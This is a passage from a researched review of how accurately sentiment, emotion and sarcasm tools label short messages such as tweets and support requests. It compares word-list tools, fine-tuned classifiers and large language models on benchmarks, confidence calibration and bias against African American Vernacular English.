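The rate at which two tools agree limits their average accuracy, and this limit can be calculated without human labels. When two tools label a tweet differently, at least one is wrong. VADER and TextBlob differ on 31% of the tweets, so together they make at least 31 errors per 100 tweets, and their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. The limit for Stanford's network and uClassify is 67%. The true figures are probably well below these limits, which assume that one tool was right whenever the two differed and that both were right whenever they agreed.

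In *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021) ran six tools on five labelled collections of reviews, tweets and headlines, about 93,000 texts in all, including machine-reworded versions of the originals. On average, each tool gave a different label from more than half of the other tools. Disagreement was highest on short financial headlines, at 62%. In many of the disagreements, one tool labelled a text positive and another labelled it negative.

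Palomino and colleagues recommend combining several tools and relying on the label only when the tools agree. Mammar Kouadri and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a majority vote among their six tools, which allows a partial check of this idea.

| Texts | Least accurate tool | Most accurate tool | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 42% | 84% | 67% |
| Financial headlines | 33% | 53% | 56% |
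| Sentences from film reviews | 46% | 76% | 61% |
| Tweets about an election debate | 31% | 70% | 54% |
| Tweets about airlines | 25% | 64% | 60% |

The vote was better than the average tool on all five collections but beat the best tool only on the headlines. Voting is therefore a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which tool suits their messages, but finding out is better. The comparison is a little unfair to ready-made tools because two of the six were neural networks that Mammar Kouadri and colleagues had trained on the original versions of these texts. One of those two was the most accurate on the Amazon reviews, the film reviews and the debate tweets.

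The airline tweets are the closest of the five to a customer-service inbox, and 69% of them are negative. Labelling them all negative would have been more accurate than any of the six tools or the vote.

Labeling a tweet only when SentiStrength, VADER and TextBlob agree would leave 48% of the Super Bowl tweets without a label. Even when the tools agree, they can be wrong, because all three depend on lists of words with fixed values. For example, all three could easily score "Great, it deleted my files again" as positive.

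Ribeiro and colleagues advise users to try several tools on a sample of their own messages before choosing one. The sample needs to be large if few of the messages are negative. With 300 hand-labelled messages, a measured accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, which is good enough for most purposes. But if 14% of the messages are negative, the sample contains only about 40 of them, and a measured recall of 60% for negative messages could be off by 15 points either way. Halving that uncertainty takes about 1,200 messages.

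## Benchmarks of large language models

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues tested how well large language models label text from written instructions alone on a set of social science tasks. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki reran 18 of those tasks with 19 newer models. They kept the test messages and instructions, but added a line asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

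In one of the tasks, the model has to choose anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise for each of 498 English tweets.

| Model | Year of test | Macro-F1 on six emotions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2023 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.51 |
| Median of the 19 newer models | 2026 | 0.47 |
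| Random guessing | | 0.17 |

Opus 5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 had three years earlier, but 14 of the 19 newer models scored lower than GPT-4. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared answers tweet by tweet with ChatGPT's from 2023. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 285 of the 498 tweets correctly, and ChatGPT classified 230 correctly. Both were wrong on 179 tweets, and Gemini was wrong on 34 that ChatGPT had classified correctly.

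Small gaps in the table don't mean much. When Ibrahim and Zaki made Gemini answer in a fixed format listing the six options, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.60. They also ran the OpenAI and Google models at a low reasoning setting, so those models may score somewhat higher with more reasoning.

### Why a classifier from 2023 is still ahead

The fine-tuned RoBERTa had the advantage of training on labelled tweets from the same collection, which Saravia and colleagues published in 2018 as CARER. How much this helps depends on where the labels came from. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) describes them as noisy labels from distant supervision, in which a program labels each message using a cue that comes with it, without anyone reading the message. For tweets, the cue is usually a hashtag the writer added, such as #angry.

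Hashtag labels like these can be wrong at random, which lowers every tool's score. They can also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the tweets, which can favor a classifier trained on the same collection. Suppose that people who tweet "I feel so lucky to have him" tend to add #love, though a reader could just as well call the tweet joyful. A classifier trained on thousands of tweets from the collection learns to answer "love". A language model given only the text may answer "joy", which is scored as a mistake.

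Ibrahim and Zaki also tested decision models, a new type of model that picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. Four open decision models with 0.4 to 2 billion parameters beat Opus 5 on the emotion task, scoring 0.66, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.81. They are weak at most other tasks, and their median scores across the tasks are between 0.40 and 0.48, compared with 0.67 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

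These models probably outscored Opus 5 because their training included this collection, or one with similar labels, rather than because they understand emotion better. A trained version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters scored 0.81, while an untrained version twice that size scored 0.49.

RoBERTa therefore probably owes most of its lead to imitating the collection's labelling habits. Random labelling errors can't be the main reason Opus 5 scores only 0.62, because they would have held RoBERTa back as well. A firmer answer would require several people to label the 498 tweets, so that both models could be scored against those labels.

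Learning someone's labelling habits can be a legitimate advantage, though. If a company has its own definition of an angry customer, a classifier trained on its past decisions will learn that definition, while a language model will use the everyday meaning unless the instruction explains the difference. The fine-tuned classifiers of 2023 still beat the best 2026 language model on 9 of the 17 tasks with a comparison.

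Definitions also cause trouble in carefully labelled text. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 sentences using definitions that tie each emotion to its trigger. Fear, for example, requires a threat that is still present. The annotators agreed well, with an F1 between them that ranged from 0.78 for joy to 0.94 for fear. Seven language models scored 0.60 to 0.67 in macro-F1. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.89 on fear but 0.31 on joy, mostly because it answered "relief" far too often. It also labelled some angry sentences as embarrassment.

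### What a confidence score is worth

If a model's mistakes came with low confidence, a person could catch many of them by checking the doubtful cases. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

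Suppose a tool labels 100 messages, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 55%. If 45 labels in the first group are correct (75%) and 22 in the second (55%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Ibrahim and Zaki used 15 bins and calculated the error for each of 15 tasks, leaving out three they had used as a pilot. The last three columns of the table give the median over those tasks. TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial decision model, in September 2026.

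| Model | Accuracy on emotion | Calibration error on emotion | Typical calibration error | Typical accuracy at 0.9 confidence or more | Typical share of answers at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 94% | 10% |
| Jev | 49% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 82% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0.33 | 0.19 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 74% | 76% |
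| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 64% | 86% |

All six models are worse calibrated on emotion than on a typical task. GPT-5.6 Luna is right about half the time. If its calibration error comes entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence on these tweets was about 88%.

Jev's confidence scores on the emotion task help identify which of its labels are more likely to be correct, but they are misleading if read as percentages. Jev gave 45% of the tweets a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right on about 70% of those, compared with about 32% of the rest.

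A user with some labelled messages can correct much of the overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of every confidence score by one fixed number. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated this number for each model from the three pilot tasks. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it is 3.35, which turns a confidence of 95% into 71%. The correction reduced that model's typical calibration error from 0.19 to 0.08. It doesn't help a model that is already well calibrated, and it made Opus 5's calibration slightly worse.

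Correcting confidence scores does not help when they carry no information. In one task, models judge whether a reply in an online peer-support conversation explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. All 19 language models had a macro-F1 below 0.33, the level of random guessing, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.72. Jev answered "not at all" for 422 of the 498 replies. It gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and 38% of those were right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. The three Claude models with the best typical calibration did no better, with calibration errors above 0.5.

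A user could not have seen this from the scores. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend hand-labelling a small sample for each new kind of label before relying on a confidence threshold. A company that has checked its tool's confidence on positive and negative messages would therefore have to check it again for anger.

Confidence is most useful for deciding which messages to pass to a stronger model. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answers when its confidence was 0.8 or higher and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Typical accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. Pairing Jev with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, at a threshold of 0.5, gave 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at about a quarter of the cost. The combination can be more accurate than the stronger model alone because the two models make different mistakes.

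Passing doubtful messages to people is more expensive. On the typical task, a threshold of 0.9 would send about 62% of messages to a person, and accuracy would be 94% if that person were always right. On the emotion task, the tweets that Jev kept would still leave 13 errors in every 100. People are not always right about emotion either, as the disagreement among the GoEmotions raters suggests.

Low confidence would still be useful if it identified the messages that people disagree about. Ibrahim and Zaki could test this on one task, the politeness of written requests, for which five people had scored every message. Across six models, they found almost no relation between confidence and disagreement. In the few statistically significant correlations, models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

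### Anger

Macro-F1 averages over all the emotions and can hide a poor result for anger. Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis*, tested four models on 1,800 Persian social media posts, 300 for each of six emotions. The posts were no longer than 100 words. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were:

| Emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
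|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Happiness | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Hate | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sadness | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Anger | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

None of the other three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) had a higher F1 for anger than Claude. Claude found most of the angry posts, but about 130 of the roughly 370 posts it labelled as angry were false alarms, including 48 that the dataset labels as surprise and 45 that it labels as hate. Mistaking hate for anger is a forgivable error, and counting those posts as angry would raise precision from 65% to about 77%. Mistaking surprise for anger is more serious for a help desk, where a customer may be surprised by a bill but not angry.

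One post in six in this test was angry, a far higher share than in most inboxes. If 5% of messages were angry and the model made errors at the same rates, only about a third of its anger flags would be correct. The real figure could be higher or lower, because Tohidi and colleagues had removed posts that fitted none of the six emotions, and most support messages fit none of them.

Language models can mistake neutral text for emotional text. *SEER* (2025) tests whether models can find the words that express an emotion. Open models from several families did best on sentences expressing anger and disgust. When the test included neutral sentences, however, the models marked evidence of emotion in up to half of them. This fits the Persian result, in which the model rarely missed anger but often labeled text as angry when readers had not.

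*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the widest comparison across languages, a competition covering 32 languages and more than 100,000 short texts. Fluent speakers rated the texts for six emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). An emotion counted as present if at least two people had marked it and the average rating was above 0.5. With five raters, one rating of 1 (low) and one of 2 (moderate) are enough, so a text can count as angry even if three of the five saw no anger in it.

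| Language | Best entry (macro-F1) | RoBERTa baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| English | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Yoruba | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Swahili | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The Hindi score is high partly because the organisers asked people to write emotional sentences on a given topic, and such sentences are easier to classify than comments written for another purpose. For languages with little text online, such as Emakhuwa, spoken in Mozambique, even the winning entry is too inaccurate for most uses.

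These systems were also custom-built. The team with the best English result combined five language models and fine-tuned two of them on the competition's data. *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) describes an entry that only added a few labelled examples to the instruction. It scored 0.75 in English, ranking 26th of 96, and its gain over RoBERTa was less than half that of the best entry.

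The organisers ranked entries by macro-F1 over all the emotions, so the ranking doesn't show how well each entry detected anger. *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) lists some of the errors that a fine-tuned language model made on anger in English, including two on sentences that many people would find hard to rank by anger. The model missed anger in "Dad thought it was just my imagination", which the raters had labelled as angry, and found it in "So you let it shatter, breaking at my feet", which they had not.

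*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that individual ratings are available for the English data, between 5 and 30 for each text. Researchers could use them to test how well a tool predicts the share of readers who see anger.

The 2026 competition on the feelings of service workers used ratings of valence and arousal, so it has no score for anger. Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems built on the 2025 data may be unreliable for individual messages and should not be used for critical decisions without expert supervision.

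### Compared with older tools

Language models are clearly better than word lists at plain sentiment. Tohidi and colleagues tested four models on 900 Persian posts, divided equally between positive, negative and neutral. All four were about 80% accurate without any training on Persian labels. Their precision for negative posts was 85% and their recall between 74% and 78%. If only about 14% of the posts were negative, as in the 2013 tweets in *SentiBench*, the same error rates would give a precision of about 65%. On those tweets, VADER's precision was 44% and its recall 59%. This is only a rough comparison because the languages and messages differ, but the gap is large.

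The advantage of large language models over trained classifiers is mainly convenience. Tohidi and colleagues cite Krugmann and Hartmann (2024), who found that language models, without training, matched or beat earlier trained classifiers on more than 3,900 texts from 20 sentiment datasets. As with the older tools, accuracy was higher on longer texts and lower when there was a neutral category. Training helps more when the categories are finer. In another study that Tohidi and colleagues cite, ChatGPT was 52% accurate at predicting the star ratings of reviews, while a fine-tuned model was 66% accurate.

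The older tools still have some advantages. VADER's scores are repeatable and easy to trace. *BRIGHTER* (2025), which introduced much of the competition's data, reports that language models' results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, language and number of examples. VADER is also free, which matters at high volume. Labelling 1,000 of the emotion tweets cost about $5 with Opus 5, $0.91 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.46 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

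The comparisons with writer labels showed that a better model can't recover what the text leaves out, though a model given the whole conversation has more information to use. None of the emotion scores above is broken down by the writer's dialect, so they can't show whether a model interprets messages in AAVE as accurately as other messages.

Sarcasm may be the clearest case in which the words mislead a model. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on sentiment and emotional intensity but had trouble detecting sarcasm.

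## Tests on sarcastic messages

A sarcastic message usually praises something bad, so a tool that relies on the words alone scores it as positive when it is negative. The error tends to be large because, as Maynard and Greenwood point out in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?* (2014), sarcastic people prefer emphatic praise ("excellent") to mild praise ("good"). One of their examples is "I love walking to work in the rain", which contains no clearly negative words. Readers recognise the sarcasm because they know that most people dislike getting wet on the way to work.

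General knowledge is not always enough to recognize sarcasm. One tweet thanks a novelist for being so entertaining at a book signing in Edinburgh. The person who posted it told researchers that the novelist had berated the poster in front of a large audience, which nobody could work out from the tweet.

The meaning of a support message can also depend on the messages before it. Suppose a customer writes "great, that was quick". Read alone, this is a thank-you, and VADER scores it +0.62 if "great" is the only word on its list. If the previous message is an apology from the help desk for taking eleven weeks to reply, the customer is obviously annoyed, but VADER's score is still +0.62 because it scores each message separately. A language model that receives both messages can compare "quick" with "eleven weeks". If the previous message had instead confirmed a refund within ten minutes, the same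 words would be sincere.

### Three ways to label sarcasm

The easiest way to build a test set is to collect posts with a tag such as #sarcasm (or "/s" on Reddit) and use untagged posts as the non-sarcastic examples. As with emotion labels taken from hashtags, nobody has to read the posts. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) lists the problems with this method. Some people use the tag to talk about sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!"), and many sarcastic posts have no tag. Writers may also add a tag mainly when they suspect that readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, so tagged posts could be one particular kind of sarcasm.

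A high score on such a test therefore shows that a model can tell tagged posts from random ones. The two groups may differ in topic, tone and punctuation as well as in sarcasm, and any of these differences can raise a classifier's score.

Another method is to ask readers whether a message is sarcastic. In one widely used collection of tweets, half originally carried a sarcasm tag, and readers judged all of them with the tags removed. Of the 1,832 tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, 831 had carried the tag, and readers had found no sarcasm in 486 of those (58%). Either many people misuse the tag or readers miss a lot of sarcasm, and the data can't show which. Oprea and Magdy also cite a study in which Indian readers of these American tweets disagreed with one another more than American readers did.

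The remaining option is to ask the authors, which is slower but avoids guessing at what they meant.

### Tweets labelled by their authors

Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to four of their own old tweets, one sarcastic and three sincere. Each person also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reword it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist then removed the tweets with unclear explanations. The final collection has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets, which average about 20 words, and none contains a tag such as #sarcasm.

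Three other people judged whether each tweet in the test portion was sarcastic, and the majority decided. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.36 and 0.39. Oprea and Magdy also trained and tested seven neural networks, including the ones with the best published results on earlier collections. These networks predate the general use of BERT for this task. The scores below are for the sarcastic category, and the last row is calculated from the share of sarcastic tweets among those the readers judged.

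| Who or what labelled the tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers, by majority | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Network with the best F1 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Network with the best precision | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Labelling every tweet sarcastic | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The human readers missed 26 of 87 sarcastic tweets and mistook 50 sincere ones for sarcasm. The misses are not surprising, given how much writers overestimate their ability to convey tone in e-mail. The networks barely did better than a program that calls everything sarcastic.

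The network with the best F1 here had scored 0.87 on a set of tweets labelled by hashtag. Part of the drop is arithmetic. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 60% of the sincere tweets, and when sincere tweets outnumber sarcastic ones four to one, those false alarms swamp the correct flags. On a test set that was half sarcastic, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.66. That is still far below 0.87, and the kind of sarcasm that people tag probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. (The network also had far fewer tweets to learn from in the new collection.)

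Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, used the method in a competition in English and Arabic. The English test set had 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic texts. The winner among 43 teams combined three fine-tuned language models, which it also trained on several other sarcasm collections. It reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.35 for the organisers' BERT baseline. Labelling all 1,400 texts sarcastic would have scored 0.25, and 15 teams did worse than that.

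In a much easier task from the same competition, the software received a sarcastic text and its author's plain rewording and had to pick the sarcastic one. The best entry was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models can evidently recognise some features of sarcastic style, but a help desk never receives the plain version for comparison and doesn't know in advance that one of two messages is sarcastic.

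Identifying the type of irony was the hardest task. The best macro-F1 over six categories, such as satire and overstatement, was 0.16. That score is unstable because macro-F1 weights each category equally, and the test set contained only one understatement and ten overstatements.

### What sarcasm costs a sentiment tool

For most users, missed sarcasm matters only if it leads to the wrong sentiment label. Maynard and Greenwood measured this with their own sentiment tool, which, like VADER, used a word list with rules for negation and emphasis. They collected 134 tweets containing #sarcasm and labelled each sentence by hand. Of the sentences the tool correctly recognised as opinions, it correctly labelled 27% as positive or negative, compared with 80% on a set of 400 general tweets.

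They then added rules that used the hashtags. For example, if a tweet had a sarcasm tag and its text was positive or neutral, the tool changed the label to negative. Accuracy on the tagged tweets rose from 27% (12 of 44 sentences) to 77% (34 of 44).

Sarcasm is easiest to detect in tweets like these, because the writers had announced it. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because people had labelled 62 of the 68 opinions in these tweets as negative, so answering "negative" every time would have been right for 91% of them. The comparison included only 44 sentences, so the 77% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

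Maynard and Greenwood found that simply reversing the sentiment label of sarcastic messages doesn't work. One tweet begins "I am not happy that I woke up at 5:15 this morning" and ends with the tags #greatstart and #sarcasm. The sarcasm applies only to "great start", so reversing the label of the whole tweet would wrongly mark the writer as happy. Other sarcastic remarks have no positive reading to reverse. "It's not like I wanted to eat breakfast anyway" is a complaint if sarcastic and roughly neutral if not.

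Sarcasm's effect on overall accuracy depends on how common it is. If 50 of 1,000 messages are sarcastic complaints, and a tool is 27% accurate on those and 80% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 77%. Sarcasm lowers accuracy by about 3 points, which a manager might never notice. But the tool gets about 36 of the 50 sarcastic complaints wrong, and those come from customers the company would most want to find.

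Adding a sarcasm detector to this inbox could easily make the sentiment labels less accurate. If it made errors at the same rates as the human readers in *iSarcasm*, it would flag 35 of the 50 sarcastic complaints and about 128 of the other 950 messages. Changing every flagged message to negative would correct around 26 complaints but mislabel every sincere thank-you among the 128. A company that only wants to find more unhappy customers might accept this, but one that wants an accurate average should not.

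### Large language models

A language model should be better than a word list at noticing that praise doesn't fit the event, because its training text describes many everyday events. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on six collections of texts. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, had an F1 of 0.82 on tweets labelled by hashtag, but only 0.40 on 299 texts from the 2022 competition, which were labelled by the people who wrote them. The second score rose to 0.52 when the prompt included two similar texts with their labels, one sarcastic and one not.

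The rarity of sarcasm in the test set explains most of the drop from 0.82, unlike the similar drop that Oprea and Magdy found. With the two examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 34 of about 38 sarcastic texts and wrongly flagged about 58 of the 261 others. On a test set that was half sarcastic, those error rates would give an F1 of about 0.85. The model was therefore reasonably good at telling sarcastic texts from others, at least in a competition where people wrote the sarcastic test texts at the organisers' request. Such texts probably signal sarcasm more clearly than everyday tweets do. Even so, nearly two thirds of the texts it flagged were not sarcastic, and sarcasm is also uncommon in most inboxes.

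Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models still perform worse than smaller classifiers trained on sarcasm data. Their results for the author-labelled texts don't establish this, because the published scores appear to be different measures. RoBERTa's precision and recall are consistent with its accuracy only if they are averages over both categories, while GPT-4's figures are for the sarcastic category alone.

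Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and on the author-labelled texts it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's F1 from 0.52 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people recognise sarcasm all at once instead of by a chain of logical steps.

Some of the errors seem to come from how the messages are phrased. GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 3 all labelled "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic, but its label in the collection is "non-sarcastic". Claude 3 labelled "i love doing laundry" as non-sarcastic, but its label in the collection is sarcastic. Some people enjoy laundry, so the correct label depends on who wrote the message.

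#### Types of sarcasm

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 690 lines of English television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm plus "not sarcastic". Four people labelled each line, and a fifth labelled all of them independently. The fifth person's macro-F1 against the others' consensus was 0.67. Five models were given each line with its surrounding dialogue, and the best, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37.

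The instruction made a large difference to accuracy. One version asked the model to reason step by step about tone and mismatch and to assume sincerity unless there was strong evidence of sarcasm. Another asked it to name the emotion the situation called for, then the emotion in the line, and compare them. The table gives the share of each type that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled correctly.

| Type | Step by step | Comparing emotions | Fifth person |
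|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |
| Deadpan (flat, no emotion) | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Raging (angry, exaggerated) | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Brooding (frustration behind politeness) | 6% | 9% | 39% |

The models often missed deadpan sarcasm, and with step-by-step instructions all five mistook it for sincerity more often than for any other type. They also defaulted to "deadpan" for lines they could not classify, including lines that weren't sarcastic. The human reader found deadpan hard to identify too.

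Brooding sarcasm is probably the type customer service sees most. Gao and colleagues give the example of a worker who answers a request for overtime with "Sure, I'd love to stay late again". Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labeled fewer than one in ten such lines. An anger detector with the same weakness would miss customers who are angry but polite, though it might still detect that a message was negative without identifying the type.

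Comparing emotions improved the results on all of these types except sincere lines, where the error rate rose from 9% to 34%. Most messages in an inbox are sincere, so the step-by-step version would produce far fewer false alarms there, though it misses more sarcasm.

#### Newer models

The models that Zhang and Gao tested are one to several generations old. Scores have since risen sharply on a related task, choosing the type of a figure of speech from four options. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test of 2026 models on this task, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a macro-F1 of 0.925, Claude Opus 5 0.920 and Claude Fable 5.1 0.915. The median of the 19 language models was 0.88.

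Naming a figure of speech is easier than deciding whether a customer was being sarcastic. Every text in the naming test is a figure of speech, so the test doesn't measure how often a model mistakes sincere messages for sarcasm. The categories also differ in their surface features, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same kind of examples scored 0.99. The test does show that current models can recognize the typical form of sarcasm, but this only partly settles whether a particular writer meant "great, that was quick" sarcastically.

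*RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the state of the art in sarcasm detection but weak on cultural nuance. *The Register Gap* (2026) gives an example from Nigeria, where switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. A test set of American tweets won't show whether a model can detect this signal.

### How much added context helps

More context should help when the cue to sarcasm lies outside the message, but the measured gains are uneven. In work that *The Register Gap* cites, Iskandardinata and colleagues (2025) added retrieved background information to the instruction. The largest gain they reported in macro-F1 for sarcasm was 9.87%.

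More context can also make sarcasm detection less accurate. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) collected 214 statements from German satirical television shows, 120 of them sarcastic. Given only a statement's transcript, which averaged about 23 words, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.82 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had 0.83. These scores may be high partly because the researchers picked short segments that seemed either likely to be sarcastic or clearly not. The models did worse when they were also given up to 15 seconds of the preceding talk.

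Tone of voice helped Gemini more than earlier dialogue did. This may be because the earlier dialogue in a satirical show is often more jokes, which don't reveal whether a line is sarcastic. Adding the sound recording to the transcript raised Gemini's score from 0.82 to 0.87. Scott and colleagues tested two other models with and without the recording. With it, one barely changed (0.62 to 0.63) and the other fell from 0.66 to 0.34. Human judges relied more on the sound than on the words, and written messages have no sound.

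Facts about a support request are often more useful context than earlier messages. A help desk usually knows when the customer first wrote, how often they have written since and whether anyone has fixed the problem. For "great, that was quick", the date of the original request is more useful than the previous ten messages, but a tool can use it only if the company includes it in the input.

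## Comparisons between dialects

The emotion benchmarks average over all writers, so a tool can score well overall and still do badly on one group's messages. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), usually by comparing it with General American English (GAE), the variety that dominates American news and universities. AAVE has its own consistent rules. "I be out every Friday" describes a habit, "she a nurse" leaves out "is", and "he ain't got no car" uses two negatives to express a single negation. Many Black Americans don't speak AAVE, and some of its speakers aren't Black.

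A tool trained mostly on GAE may misread this grammar. It may also treat terms such as the n-word or the "-ass" in "some random-ass bar" as hostile when AAVE speakers use them in friendly conversation.

### Earlier evidence from toxicity detectors

The problem first attracted attention in software that detects offensive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by online workers. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), trained a classifier on each collection, and compared the classifiers' errors between dialects.

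| Training data | False label | False positive rate, AAVE | False positive rate, white-aligned English | Accuracy, AAVE | Accuracy, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "offensive" | 46% | 9% | 94% | 88% |
| 100,000 tweets | "abusive" | 26% | 5% | 81% | 83% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAVE tweets than on other tweets, even though it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAVE tweets as offensive. Most of the AAVE tweets in that collection must have been labelled "offensive", so flagging them was usually scored as correct. Someone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the tool favoured AAVE speakers.

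Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from a Google sister company, showed the same weakness. It scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, although AAVE speakers understand the second as harmless.

The labels caused part of the difference between dialects. Sap and colleagues asked new workers, about three quarters of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes for 42.5% of the AAVE tweets. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and explained that some of its words are usually harmless, and to 30.1% when they gave the author's likely race instead. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and with all five, the classifiers predicted "abusive" more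 often for AAVE.

Later audits found similar problems in ready-made tools. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested three sentiment tools, including VADER and TextBlob, and a set of toxicity detectors on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, and found that most were biased against AAVE expressions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they flagged too many reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group now uses for itself.

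### Anger in Los Angeles tweets

Offensiveness and anger are different, but a tool could easily label text as both because of the same words. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, using tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They removed tweets that contained links or had five or fewer words and punctuation marks in total, which left 2.7 million.

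Each tweet received a dialect density score, which measures how many AAVE features the tweet contains. A program looks for features that linguists have documented, such as "ain't", a missing "is", the habitual "be" and certain slang words, scales each from 0 to 1, and averages them. Density was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.68), which suggests that the program detects roughly what it should.

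Dorn and colleagues then drew 875 tweets, about half of them with an AAVE density of at least 0.07. Twelve people rated each of seven emotions in the tweets as absent, slight or strong. Three of the twelve were African American speakers of AAVE, and their ratings alone determined the labels of the AAVE-dense tweets. Everyone's ratings counted for the rest. An emotion was normally labelled present if two people rated it slight or one rated it strong.

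Three of the seven tools tested, the NRC Emotion Lexicon and two small open language models, were too inaccurate to be worth comparing, with average F1 scores of 0.20 or less. The other four were SpanEmo, a BERT-based classifier popular in social science; a RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions; GPT-4o-mini; and Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini tuned on oral histories, folk tales and community publications. The study gives both false positive rates only for SpanEmo. The other rates below are estimates from the published ratios and overall rates.

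| Tool | False positive rate for anger, AAVE-dense tweets | False positive rate for anger, other tweets | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 60% | 25% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa (GoEmotions) | about 24% | about 10% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 21% | about 7% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | about 18% | about 7% | 2.6 |

For disgust, the rate also more than doubled in three of the four tools. Joy showed the reverse pattern. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in AAVE-dense tweets as in the others, but it missed only about 9% overall, so the two rates were probably near 15% and 4%.

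#### Swearing without hostility

Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each emotion and each labeller, human or machine, to estimate how much the label shifts when one feature is present and the others stay the same. They then averaged the size of the statistically significant shifts.

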